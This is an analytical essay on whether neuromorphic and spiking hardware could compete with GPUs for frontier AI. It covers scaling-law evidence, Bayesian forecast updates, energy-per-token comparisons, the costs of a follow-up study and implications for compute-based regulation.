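In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker introduced the idea of the "hardware lottery", in which methods win because they suit existing machines. Deep learning is one of Hooker's main examples. Researchers had backpropagation by the 1980s, but deep networks only took off once people could run them on GPUs, which companies had developed for video games.

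Kudithipudi and colleagues argue that the same thing is now holding back brain-inspired methods, and that better neuromorphic machines would let researchers find out what those methods can do. This is plausible, but it doesn't invalidate the October study's results. A GPU may run a spiking network inefficiently, but it computes the right answer. A neuromorphic chip would reach about the same loss after the same number of counted operations, so it could make each operation more efficient but wouldn't change the multiplier of 14. The lottery may have affected the multiplier indirectly, since researchers have spent years adapting transformers to GPUs and much less time improving spiking models.

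Hooker's argument also applies to software, where the neuromorphic field is clearly behind. Someone who writes a model in PyTorch, the standard tool for deep learning, can run it on many kinds of GPU without knowing how they work. Kudithipudi and colleagues report that neuromorphic tools often require detailed knowledge of one chip. They found no equivalent of the mainstream software that optimizes a finished model for large-scale use, and few tools for moving a model between different kinds of neuromorphic hardware.

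Kudithipudi and colleagues want the field to agree on common formats for describing spiking networks, as mainstream AI did with ONNX. They also suggest following early deep learning tools such as Torch and Theano, which put flexibility before efficiency. Those tools attracted researchers, who then built faster ones. Developers would still have to decide what their tools should describe, since Kudithipudi and colleagues aren't sure that neurons and synapses are the right building blocks.

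### From prototype to mass production

Loihi 2 came out in September 2021, and Hala Point followed in April 2024. At 40% a year, GPUs would have become more than twice as efficient in that time. That gap isn't unusually long. Hooker's essay cites an estimate that developing a next-generation chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million. Google took about 15 months to go from design to deployment of its first AI chip, the TPU, but it was building a digital chip for its own data centers and already knew what software would run on it.

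A chip that reaches the market late also has less time to earn back its cost. Epoch AI found that leading AI chips were last used to train a frontier model a median of 3.9 years after release. Newer chips replace them at the frontier, although the older ones can stay in use elsewhere.

Digital neuromorphic chips would be fairly straightforward to make in large numbers, since they use standard transistors. They might also avoid the bottleneck in high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on and three companies make. Epoch AI describes the supply of this memory as perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. A chip like Loihi 2 doesn't need it because it stores its weights on the chip itself. But storing weights this way takes extra silicon, which would have to come from advanced factories. Nearly all leading AI chips come from one company, TSMC, though Intel made Loihi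 2 in its own factories.

Analog chips are harder to make because their memory devices have to be reliable as well as small. Kudithipudi and colleagues list the properties they want in a new memory technology, including operation below 1 volt, features smaller than 10 nanometers and an endurance of more than 10¹⁷ write cycles, enough to rewrite a device a billion times a second for three years.

Storing a neural network's weights takes far less endurance. In a training run with a million updates, a device that receives one pulse per update only has to survive a million pulses. A flash memory cell typically wears out after 10,000 to 100,000 full writes, so it suits inference much better than training. The flash chips that Feng and colleagues used only ran models that had already been trained.

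Yield, the share of devices that work, could be a problem even if each device is quite reliable. With a pair of devices for each weight, a trillion-parameter model needs 2 trillion devices. If one in 10,000 is faulty, there will be 200 million faults. A neural network can probably tolerate many of these, especially after some retraining. But the faults would be in different places on every chip, so a manufacturer might have to adjust the model for each chip separately. This would be a serious expense for a company running thousands of copies of the same model.

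### The proponents' plan

In January 2025, Kudithipudi and colleagues, including researchers from Intel, Google DeepMind and Sandia, published a plan in *Nature* for scaling up neuromorphic computing. They hope for an equivalent of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. AlexNet ran on two GPUs, so they expect a neuromorphic breakthrough could also come from a small system and attract money for larger ones.

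In the short term, they want prototype machines that outsiders can use and open software that works with mainstream tools. They then propose large shared test systems that combine different kinds of hardware, a common set of benchmarks, and research on machines that keep learning after deployment. They leave safety-critical uses for the final stage. They don't expect a single design to win, and they advise companies to choose demonstrations that matter to whoever pays for the energy, which for a chatbot is the company that runs it rather than its users.

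They also suggest that sparse activity could make the "slope of model scaling steeper", allowing larger models or longer training. If this means that hardware costs rise more slowly as models grow, a better chip layout might achieve it. There is no sign yet of a steeper slope in the relationship between loss and compute, since the compute multiplier for spiking models hasn't clearly fallen with scale.

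The plan is reasonable for a field that still needs to find its best use, but it is incomplete as a route to frontier AI because it includes no budget and no target for training compute or a language model's loss. Kudithipudi and colleagues acknowledge that users won't switch without a clear advantage. They contrast their field with quantum computing, which attracted billions of dollars partly because Shor's algorithm offers a formal speedup on the important problem of factoring large numbers. Neuromorphic computing has no comparable proof, and they think this has reduced investment.

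Far less money is spent on neuromorphic chips than on computing for frontier AI. Kudithipudi and colleagues cite a forecast that the market for neuromorphic chips would reach $556.6 million by 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly the forecast market size every five days.

Private investors have started to commit larger sums. Unconventional AI, the company behind the simulated oscillator system Un-0, announced in December 2025 that it had raised $475 million in its first funding round, at a valuation of $4.5 billion. The $475 million should be enough to design and test several chips, but it is only a little over 1% of the estimated $35 billion cost of the New Carlisle data center. Building at frontier scale would therefore require either much more investment or a large customer.

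## How much should weak or missing scaling laws count in a forecast?

A missing scaling law should lower a forecast for neuromorphic computing a lot only if many capable groups have looked for one, and few seem to have done so before 2026. Spiking language models now have a scaling law, and the weak results it describes are stronger evidence against these models than the earlier lack of a law was. Such laws matter mainly for forecasts about training large models, and much less for those about sensors, robots or chips that run trained models.

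The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, puts the chance that neuromorphic hardware will be dominant when transformative AI arrives at 1–3%, partly because the field has "no proven scaling law". The range appears to be a judgment rather than a calculation, so it's hard to tell how much the missing law affected it.

A hypothetical example shows how much a scaling law could change the forecast. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some neuromorphic method can compete with transformers at large scale, and a 10% chance that, if one can, companies build enough of the hardware in time. The product is 2%, the middle of the wiki's range. A scaling law mostly affects the first number. Even if it raised that number to 100%, the forecast would rise only to 10%, unless companies also built the hardware faster because of the law.

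### Other forecasts

No one else seems to have published a probability for the same event or surveyed experts about it. The closest forecasts are about different events.

In late 2025, a small play-money prediction market, *Will the first AI Superintelligence be installed on a classical computer*, gave 70% to a classical computer, 13% to a quantum computer and 15% to "other". Analog chips and oscillator machines would presumably count as "other", but a digital spiking chip like Loihi 2 could easily count as classical. The 15% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the probability of neuromorphic hardware.

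Haiku (2025), a user of the forecasting site Metaculus, asked about the price of hardware rather than its design in *Will an AGI be trained on cheap, accessible hardware before 2040?* Thirteen forecasters put the chance at 5%. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Which of the following companies will announce a new neuromorphic chip* covered product announcements up to June 2023, so a company could have met its conditions with a chip that hardly anyone used.

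Market analysts expect growth, but in small devices. Digital Engineering 24/7 reports a forecast by Jon Peddie Research that sales of spiking chips will grow from $87–340 million in 2025 to $3.3–4.1 billion sometime between 2031 and 2034. Connected everyday devices would bring in 45% of the revenue, running AI models on devices 30%, and autonomous systems 20%. The average price would fall from $45 to $9–12 by 2031, when manufacturers would ship over 100 million chips a year. Neuromorphic chips could therefore become very common without running any large model, which is one reason to define "dominance" when forecasting it.

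The consultancy Gartner (2025) forecasts that future AI supercomputing platforms will combine neuromorphic computing with ordinary processors, GPUs and specialised AI chips, but it gives no probability.

### What the absence could mean

A missing scaling law can hold back even a technology that would scale well. A company deciding whether to spend $140 million on a training run wants to know roughly how well the model will perform. Merrill and colleagues could predict this for their large hybrid, but nobody could have done so for a spiking model before October 2026.

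Some hardware companies seem to agree that they need a scaling law. Extropic, a startup that makes chips from randomly switching circuits, published its own in September 2026 along with a family of language models for its hardware. *Z1T* (2026) presents the law as a way to "kickstart an era of scaling inference" on such chips and to choose features for the next ones.

The absence of scaling laws is also evidence about the technology itself. Several groups have trained spiking language models since 2023. If one of them had seen loss fall as quickly as a transformer's, it would have had good reason to train models of a few more sizes and publish the curve.

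On the other hand, the team that finally ran the test was small. Saunders and colleagues are an independent researcher and two people at an institution called X School, and they used computing time donated by the cloud company Lambda. If three people could run the test with donated computing time, the delay was most likely because most of the field was busy with small devices, rather than because the method needed to mature.

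Loss isn't the same thing as capability, but the difference doesn't clearly favor neuromorphic systems. A language model's loss doesn't measure fast reactions or learning after deployment, which neuromorphic researchers care about. It can also overstate a weak system's ability, as it did with the linear models that matched a transformer's loss but were worse at finding facts in long texts.

A better objection is that energy efficiency might decide the matter. Katti and colleagues recount that the energy efficiency of computing doubled about every 1.57 years for decades, a gain of about 55% a year. Recent estimates for AI chips are only 30% to 40% a year. Katti and colleagues also write that the best conventional systems are now approaching about 100 femtojoules per operation, and that standard transistor technology can't easily go lower.

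An H100 uses roughly 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation at its peak speed, about seven times the floor. If GPU efficiency improved 40% a year, it would reach the floor in a little under six years. The floor isn't a precise limit, since operations on numbers with fewer bits need less energy. But if GPU efficiency stalled, a competitor with a poor compute multiplier and very efficient hardware would no longer have to keep up with improving GPUs. This would help analog and physics-based machines most, because digital spiking chips use the same transistors as GPUs and would face the same floor.

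### Absence as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Let S be the claim that a neuromorphic method can compete with transformers at large scale, and let E be the observation that nobody has published a scaling law in which one does. Then

P(S | E) = P(S) × P(E | S) / [P(S) × P(E | S) + P(not S) × P(E | not S)]

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance that S is true. If S is true, a serious test has a 70% chance of producing a favorable law, so the chance of seeing none is 0.3. If S is false, a test might still produce a misleadingly favorable law 10% of the time, so the chance of seeing none is 0.9. If somebody certainly ran the test, the result is

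0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.03 / 0.84 ≈ 3.6%

The missing law cuts the forecast by almost two-thirds. But if nobody ran the test, there would be no law whether S was true or false, and the forecast should stay at 10%. Let q be the probability that somebody ran a serious test. The two likelihoods become 1 − 0.7q and 1 − 0.1q:

| Chance that somebody ran the test | P(E given S) | P(E given not S) | Forecast after seeing no law |
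|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.90 | 3.6% |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.95 | 7.1% |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.99 | 9.5% |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 10% |

So the disagreement about missing laws is largely about q. For spiking language models before October 2026, q was probably low, but researchers may have run tests that nobody else heard about. Researchers whose small models fail to train have no reason to build larger ones and little reason to write a paper. Zhou, Guo and colleagues did report that one type of spiking attention never converged on text, and it would be surprising if nobody else had seen a similar failure.

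For training without backpropagation, q was higher. Filipovich and colleagues seriously tested direct feedback alignment in 2022, and the method did badly. That result doesn't carry over to spiking networks trained with surrogate gradients or to analog arrays, because those use backpropagation.

The same arithmetic can be applied in reverse to the wiki's estimate. Suppose a forecaster is at 2% and has already counted the missing law as a reason for doubt. If they assumed that somebody had certainly run the test, removing that reason would raise the forecast to 5.8%. If they assumed only a 10% chance that somebody had, it would rise to 2.1%. In both cases, the forecast is as low as a few percent mainly for other reasons, unless the forecaster started out much more optimistic than that.

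Forecasters can also easily count the same problem twice. Poor software and a lack of money make neuromorphic success less likely, and they also help explain why nobody fitted a scaling law. Forecasters who have already lowered their estimate for both reasons should therefore give the missing law less weight.

Since October, forecasters have had a measured result to consider for spiking language models. The first test found that they needed about 14 times as much compute as a transformer, with no clear sign of improvement at larger scale. First attempts are often bad, and the redesigned LSTM shows that a poor early result can be misleading. If the chance of such a result is 50% when S is true and 90% when it is false, a forecast of 9.5% falls to

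0.095 × 0.5 / (0.095 × 0.5 + 0.905 × 0.9) ≈ 5.5%

With these numbers, one weak result moves the forecast by four percentage points, while years without any result moved it by half a point. The likelihoods are guesses, and someone who thinks SpikeGPT was an especially poor design to test should set them closer together. For analog in-memory computing, the update should go the other way, because the multiplier in its first scaling curves is only about 1.7, although those curves came from a simulation.

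### Three extrapolations of the spiking cost

The result for spiking models would be much less discouraging if the extra loss caused by spikes alone disappeared at larger scale. In Saunders and colleagues' comparison table, this extra loss falls from 0.338 to 0.225 nats over four budgets, or by about 0.075 nats for each tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster might want to know how large it would be at 10²⁵ FLOPs, a million times the largest budget in the paper's main grid.

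The extra loss is 0.225 nats at 10¹⁹ FLOPs. If it keeps falling linearly with the logarithm of compute, by 0.075 nats per tenfold increase, it reaches zero at 10²² FLOPs. A power law, with a fall of about 24% per tenfold increase, fits the values at the four compute budgets about as well. It would leave 0.225 × 0.76⁶, or about 0.04 nats, at 10²⁵ FLOPs.

The third possibility comes from the paper's other set of losses, which is probably more accurate. In that set, the loss penalty stops falling after 3×10¹⁸ FLOPs. If it has plateaued, it will still be about 0.23 nats at 10²⁵ FLOPs.

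| Reading of the data | Cost at 10²⁰ | Cost at 10²² | Cost at 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.15 | 0 | −0.23 |
| Power law | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Plateau | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The straight line can't hold at every scale, because past 10²² FLOPs it implies that adding spikes makes a model better, and by 10²⁵ FLOPs the implied improvement would be larger than the entire reducible loss of a good transformer. The trend could still be straight up to about 10²¹ FLOPs and flatter after that.

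We can't tell from the data which reading is right. Within the range Saunders and colleagues tested, the straight line and the power law never differ by more than about 0.004 nats. Repeated spiking runs varied by up to 0.003 nats, and the non-spiking baselines had only one run per configuration, so their variation is unknown. Extrapolated to 10²⁵ FLOPs, the two fits differ by more than 0.25 nats. The plateau depends on nearly equal penalties at the two largest budgets, and an error of a few hundredths in either would remove it.

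The separate run at 10²⁰ FLOPs, where spiking adds an estimated 0.19 to 0.24 nats of loss, is slight evidence for the plateau. For the power law to be right, the dense model would need a loss of about 2.59 at that budget, but extending its curve gives 2.52 to 2.57. The difference is a few hundredths of a nat, and nobody has measured the dense model's loss at that budget.

Plateaus in data like these call for caution for another reason. The performance gap between RWKV and transformers also looks flat in this study, over a 33-fold range of compute, yet newer recurrent models match transformers at much larger compute budgets. Those models have different designs, so they don't prove that RWKV's gap would close, but they do show that a flat gap over this range doesn't mean recurrent models in general will always lag behind transformers.

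What the cost at 10²⁵ FLOPs would mean in compute is less obvious. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the reducible loss of a compute-optimal transformer shrinks as C^−0.178 and is only about 0.09 nats at that budget. If R is the reducible loss of a model without spikes and c is the spiking cost, the compute multiplier due to spikes is

m = ((R + c) / R)^(1/0.178)

An extra loss of 0.05 nats gives a compute multiplier of about 10, and an extra loss of 0.23 nats gives about 1,000. These estimates are rough, since the Chinchilla constants come from other text, and at 10¹⁹ FLOPs the formula gives about 3 where the measured losses gave about 4. Still, even under the power law, where the extra loss almost disappears, spiking models would be at a greater disadvantage in compute than they are now.

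### Which role is the forecast about?

A loss-versus-compute law matters most for training frontier models because it predicts how much compute training will need. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, whether a neuromorphic system needs 10 or 1,000 times as much compute as a conventional one would determine whether any plausible energy saving could make up the difference. Training is also where the evidence for neuromorphic hardware is weakest, since large spiking models are still trained on GPUs.

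A weak or missing scaling law matters little when forecasting how well neuromorphic hardware will serve an ordinary transformer that has already been trained. *CHIPSMORE* (Chong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a design that holds a language model's weights in a mixture of analog resistive memory and digital memory that computes in place. Running Mistral-7B, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, the simulated design produced up to 2.38 times as many tokens per second as an H100 and was 27 times as energy-efficient. Mistral-7B's loss before it goes on the chip is already known, so the forecaster doesn't need a scaling law to predict it. The forecaster does need to know how much accuracy the model loses to noise, whether that gets worse for larger models, and whether a physical chip would come close to the simulated energy figures, and the usual scaling law doesn't help with any of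 these. It does matter for serving spiking models, because a worse law means a larger model for the same quality, and so more energy per token.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Rager and Webster expect a similar division of labor for networks of nanowires, tiny wires that form their own random connections. A conventional computer would find good settings by backpropagation and feed them to the device as an extra input, and the device would then work alone. They call it a potential standard for inference, but researchers can't yet control how such networks change their connections, so this is much less likely to succeed than a memory chip that runs Mistral.

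Scaling laws are almost irrelevant for small devices. The chip described in Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (2026) classifies emotional states from the brain's electrical signals in 18 microseconds, using 97.5% less energy than standard models. Its users need a network that does one task accurately enough today on battery power, and how much its loss would fall with a million times more training doesn't matter to them.

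Robots are a larger version of the same case. *WRC2026* (Wei, 2026), a Chinese report from that year's World Robot Conference, describes neuromorphic computing as entering robots through perception and low-level control. At the conference, Alois Knoll of the Technical University of Munich asked whether the world could afford the electricity for 1 to 10 billion humanoid robots that depend on today's way of computing. A robot's reflexes could run on a spiking chip while a transformer does the planning, so only a forecast that the planner will also be neuromorphic needs a scaling law for large models.

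That leaves hybrid systems, in which neuromorphic hardware runs part of a large model. Extropic's design is the most explicit example. Each random switching element on its Z1 chip connects to only 16 others, so the company built a transformer-like model in which each layer output receives four inputs, with 4-bit weights. The Z1 chips would run these sparse layers, and conventional programmable chips would run the rest. Extropic reports that loss scales in parallel with that of ordinary transformers, with the number of connections as an extra variable, and estimates that the system would use over 100 times less energy than a GPU.

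The energy figure is the company's own estimate. But the law addresses how much worse the whole model gets when some of its parts have to fit unusual hardware, which is the right question for a hybrid. A law for a purely spiking model could be too pessimistic for a hybrid, because designers can leave the parts that would degrade most on a conventional chip.

The wiki's 1–3% estimate is the chance that neuromorphic computing becomes dominant. The chance that advanced AI systems include some neuromorphic parts could be much higher, so the estimate is not a basis for predicting that robots in 2035 won't have spiking sensors.

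### Does AI-assisted research shorten the path?

AI could help neuromorphic researchers with what they lack, such as software and people to run experiments. The best evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from a frontier lab, Anthropic, which the independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times if models from other labs are included.

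Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report also concerns one company with a great deal of computing power, so it's an uncertain guide to a university group working with a single chip.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the doubling implies. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve two to three times as fast for progress as a whole to double. Better methods in turn take both labor and experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally,

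speed of finding new methods ∝ √(labor × compute for experiments)

so a two- to threefold speed-up with the same compute takes four to nine times as much effective labor. Cotra's guess for the current figure is around ten, because new ideas keep getting harder to find.

In this model, ten times the labor with the same compute would speed up neuromorphic research by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, the same as for GPU research. AI already does some of this work. *Syn2Logic* (2026), a tool for designing neuromorphic hardware, was written by hand, but its developer used Claude models to describe networks for it, convert some of them from other simulators and help analyze the experiments.

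But if AI speeds up GPU and neuromorphic development equally, it doesn't help neuromorphic chips catch up. By the formula m × g^t, with m = 14 and g = 1.4, a spiking system that ships in three years needs about a 38-fold energy advantage per operation over today's GPUs. If AI doubles the pace of GPU progress, g becomes 1.4², or 1.96. If it also halves the neuromorphic chip's development time to 1.5 years, the required advantage is 14 × 1.96^1.5, which is still about 38.

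Hardware development is unlikely to speed up that uniformly. If half of the three years is spent on manufacturing and testing, and AI halves only the rest, the chip ships after 2.25 years and the target rises to about 64. GPU makers also have to wait for factories, so g probably wouldn't fully double. But much of the progress on GPUs comes from software that works on chips people already own, while a neuromorphic chip has to be built before anyone can improve the software running on it.

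AI assistance could also raise or lower m itself. An automated search could simulate thousands of spiking designs on GPUs, without needing a factory, and might well find one better than SpikeGPT. Meanwhile, frontier labs are using their best models to improve the architectures they already sell. Each improvement that halves the compute a transformer needs, and doesn't carry over to spiking models, doubles m. I expect the second effect to be larger for now, because far more researchers and computing power are devoted to transformers.

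Faster AI research also lowers the chance that neuromorphic hardware is dominant when transformative AI arrives, though it may raise its chance of becoming dominant a few years later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as showing no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, and Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If anything like that happened, the first transformative systems would almost certainly run on hardware that companies have already ordered. Those systems might then design much better neuromorphic machines.

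### Policies that assume conventional hardware

Some AI rules measure a model by the number of floating-point operations used to train it. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This rule could easily be applied to a spiking model trained on GPUs. But if that model needed 14 times as much training compute as a transformer to perform equally well, it would cross the threshold when it was only as good as a transformer trained with about 7×10²³ operations.

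Training compute would be harder to count on neuromorphic hardware. Rager and Webster equate one synaptic operation with about 10 FLOPs, based on networks that classify handwritten digits, and warn that other tasks could give a different rate. Counting each synaptic operation as one multiplication and one addition gives 2 FLOPs. The same training run could therefore fall on either side of a compute threshold, depending on the conversion. Analog arrays raise a similar problem for export controls that restrict chips by digital operations per second.

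Chip controls also rely on very few factories being able to make the best chips. Digital neuromorphic chips need similar factories, so they wouldn't change this much. Self-assembling nanowire networks might change it more. Rager and Webster think people could eventually make them without a cleanroom, which would make it harder for governments to monitor who is building what. Nobody has yet used such a network for anything close to a large language model.

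## What evidence would change the assessment?

Six kinds of evidence would most change a forecast for neuromorphic computing, and at least one of them takes few resources to get. The thresholds below are judgments, and a result between those in the two columns should leave a forecast roughly unchanged.

| Evidence | Would raise a forecast | Would lower it | Role most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger scaling study of spiking models | spiking cost under 0.10 nats at 10²¹ FLOPs | over 0.18 nats | training large models |
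| Energy per token at equal loss, several billion parameters | a third of a current GPU's or less | more than the GPU's | running trained models |
| Analog training of 100 million parameters on real devices | less total energy than a GPU at equal loss | more energy, or training fails | training large models |
| Scaling curve for a local learning rule | exponent at least 95% of backpropagation's | under 80% | learning on the chip itself |
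| Reinforcement learning, long texts and reasoning | at least 90% of a transformer's gains | under 70% | general-purpose models |
| Order from a leading AI lab or cloud company | $1 billion of chips in service | a large buyer tries the chips and drops them | running trained models |

### A larger spiking study

Saunders and colleagues measured how much spiking adds to a model's loss. Extrapolated to 10²¹ FLOPs, the added loss is about 0.08 nats with a straight line, 0.13 with a power law and 0.23 with a plateau. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, spiking alone would then multiply the compute a model needs by about 2, 4 or 8, respectively. The multiplier is about 3 at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so it shrinks with scale only if the added loss at 10²¹ FLOPs is below roughly 0.10 nats. The upper threshold of 0.18 nats is halfway between the power-law and plateau estimates.

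These differences are far larger than the variation between repeated spiking runs, so three seeds per model should be plenty. The models without spikes also need repeated runs, because the increase in loss from spiking is calculated from the losses of both models.

The study should include a spiking transformer as well as spiking RWKV, since nearly half the handicap of the October models came from the RWKV backbone. Zhou and colleagues have trained spiking transformers with a billion parameters, but on far too little text to give a useful scaling curve.

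If the October fit holds, the best spiking model at 10²¹ FLOPs would have about 8.6 billion parameters and train on 19 billion tokens. Saunders and colleagues updated the weights after every 16,384 tokens, which would mean 1.2 million updates in a row. A larger study would probably use bigger batches to spread the work over more GPUs. It should also repeat the runs at one of the old compute budgets with the new batch size, to check that the spiking penalty doesn't depend on batch size.

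More budgets would also give a more precise estimate of how fast the best model size grows. Saunders and colleagues estimated that exponent at 0.454 with two budgets, 0.537 with three and 0.556 with four, so the estimate may not have settled yet.

Suppose a spiking method that can compete with transformers would pass this test 60% of the time, and one that can't would pass 15% of the time. A forecaster who gives spiking models a 5.5% chance of competing at large scale should then raise that estimate to about 19% after a pass and lower it to just under 3% after a failure. Neither result should much affect forecasts for sensors or for chips that run ordinary transformers.

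### What it would cost

An Nvidia H100 running at about 40% of its peak does 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so one run of 10²¹ FLOPs takes about 700 GPU-hours. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an H100 rental price of $2.95 per hour in late November 2026. One run without spikes would therefore cost about $2,000.

For each of the four kinds of model (a transformer and RWKV, each with and without spikes), a reasonable design has five sizes per budget and two repeats of the best size, for a total of 28 runs per budget.

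The slowdown from simulating spikes is the least certain input. A model with one time step per token does the same matrix multiplications as an ordinary network, but the GPU also has to update the neurons' potentials, often with poorly optimized code. For that model, a twofold slowdown seems a fair guess. A spiking transformer that takes four time steps per token would be about four times slower.

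| Version of the study | Runs | No slowdown | Spiking runs 2 times slower | 4 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOPs only | 28 | $57,000 | $86,000 | $143,000 |
| The same, plus one run of each kind at 10²² | 32 | $139,000 | $209,000 | $348,000 |
| Full grids at 10²¹, 3×10²¹ and 10²² | 84 | $0.8 million | $1.2 million | $2.0 million |

Prices vary by provider. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that the median advertised price in mid-October was $3.53 an hour, which would add about 20% to the bill. Learning-rate tests, failed runs and salaries would add more. Even so, the smallest version would probably cost less than $250,000 in computing and would be enough to distinguish a plateau from a continued fall.

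The smallest spiking study would take about 29,000 H100-hours, assuming a twofold slowdown. Conventional AI research often uses this much computing. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026), which studies how to start training a large model from a smaller one, lists 182 runs that together took about 35,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Most of the runs used the L40S, a slower card than the H100. At its estimated rate of spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic could have paid for the spiking study in a little over a minute.

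So money can't be the main reason the test hasn't been done. It is partly that the October study is only two months old, and the rest is probably a lack of interest. The missing test is therefore weak evidence that spiking models scale badly, but good evidence that few well-funded groups expect them to scale well.

The lack of a published scaling curve for spiking chips will become stronger evidence with time, because a company that sells them would gain far more than $86,000 from a good one. If no company has published a curve by the end of 2027, forecasters should start to suspect that somebody ran the test and got a disappointing result. Saunders and colleagues write that testing more budgets above 10²⁰ FLOPs would settle the question, but they don't give a date for a follow-up.

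### Energy per token at equal loss

A neuromorphic chip has to beat a well-run GPU, and those are much more efficient than the comparisons in neuromorphic papers tend to suggest. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the energy one H100 used per generated token while it handled different numbers of requests at once:

| Model | 1 request | 16 requests | 64 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
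| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 4.03 J | 0.29 J | 0.09 J |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 12.85 J | 0.88 J | 0.30 J |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, quantized | 8.16 J | 0.60 J | 0.23 J |

The language model that Abreu and colleagues ran on Loihi 2 used 0.405 joules per token. With 64 requests, the H100 used less than a quarter of that energy per token to run a model more than 20 times larger. Abreu and colleagues' own H100 baseline, a transformer with only 370 million parameters, used at least 5.5 joules per token, more than Verma measured for an 8-billion-parameter model with a single request. Some of their prompts were much longer than Verma's, but software probably accounts for a good part of the difference.

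A fair test would compare neuromorphic hardware with a current GPU that uses tuned software and quantized weights. Both systems would run models of at least 3 billion parameters whose losses on the same text differ by no more than 0.02 nats. If the models use different tokenizers, the researchers should compare loss and energy per character instead of per token. They should also measure the energy each whole system uses, including communication between chips.

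The neuromorphic chip and the GPU also have to be tested on the same workload. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) shows that energy per token can fall while energy per request rises. Suppose each request uses a fixed 20 joules plus 0.1 joules per token. A 100-token answer then takes 30 joules, or 0.3 per token, and a 1,000-token answer takes 120 joules, or 0.12 per token. A chip tested on long answers would look better per token than a GPU tested on short ones, even if the two were equally efficient.

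The threshold is a third of the GPU's energy because GPUs that improve by 40% a year would erase a threefold lead in a little over three years, about as long as it takes to bring a new chip to market. A tenfold lead would last almost seven years and should change a forecast much more. For Verma's 8-billion-parameter model, a threefold lead means using less than about 1.3 joules per token with one request and 0.03 joules with 64. A chip that meets the threshold only with one request would be promising for robots and personal devices, but it would have to meet it with many requests to compete in data centers.

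Today's chips could certainly be more energy-efficient. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for generating text, reports that Nvidia's newer B300 used 0.994 joules per token when running a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a long context for one user, 1,120 times the energy of the arithmetic alone. With 16 users, arithmetic still accounted for only about a quarter of a percent of the total. Most of the energy goes to other things, such as moving data, which neuromorphic designs are meant to reduce. But designers could also pursue the same savings by giving conventional chips better memory.

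Calculated energy figures shouldn't be enough to pass this test, because they can be wrong by more than the energy advantage a chip would need to pass. Abreu and colleagues' early estimate for Loihi 2, for example, was too low by a factor of nearly seven. *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also relies on a calculation, estimating energy per token from the number of operations and memory transfers in part of the network.

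### Analog training on real devices

The largest fully analog network trained on physical hardware has about 205,000 weights, so one with 100 million would be nearly 500 times larger. According to Wu and colleagues, even in simulation, most analog training studies stop at a few million parameters. The larger studies before theirs either adjusted already trained models or assumed that engineers could set each device precisely.

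To change the assessment, a team would have to train a transformer from scratch on real arrays and measure all the energy used, including by the converters and the digital components. It should then repeat the run on a second set of chips, since the first set might be unusually good by chance.

Any energy saving at equal loss would count as a pass, because a design that keeps a third of the arithmetic digital can't save much. To save more, the arrays would have to compute the weight changes themselves. In principle, this reduces the number of steps to update a layer of width D from about D² to about D, or from a million to a thousand for a layer 1,000 wide. Achieving this at 100 million parameters, despite the precision that gradients need, would justify a much larger change in the assessment than only reproducing the simulation.

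Even a smaller experiment would be useful. If the simulator correctly predicted the loss of a 5-million-parameter model trained on real devices, its curve up to 124 million parameters would be much more credible. Wu and colleagues plan to match their simulations more closely to measured devices and to use less precise converters, but they give no date. A failed training run would provide little evidence about analog inference.

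### A curve for a local learning rule

If the slopes that Filipovich and colleagues measured in 2022 held, the compute multiplier for direct feedback alignment would grow about sixfold with every tenfold increase in the compute used with backpropagation.

If a local learning rule had 95% of backpropagation's scaling exponent, its compute multiplier relative to backpropagation would only double over a millionfold increase in compute, whereas at 80% it would grow 32-fold. A convincing study would train language models over at least a hundredfold range of compute, tune a backpropagation baseline just as carefully, and use a strictly local rule rather than one that sends errors back through the whole network.

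A pass would matter most for forecasts about chips that learn after deployment and about whether neuromorphic machines could one day do their own large-scale training. Most forecasters already expect a fail, so a pass should change these forecasts a lot and a fail only slightly.

### Abilities that loss can miss

A spiking model could match a transformer's loss and still be worse at tasks people use it for, as linear models were at finding facts in long texts. Low precision may cause a similar problem. In Verma's comparison, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stored in a 4-bit format scored 1.3 percentage points lower than the original on MMLU but 3.8 points lower on GSM8K's math problems. That is only one pair of models, but the result is consistent with the large drop on GSM8K when researchers ran a Llama model on noisy analog chips.

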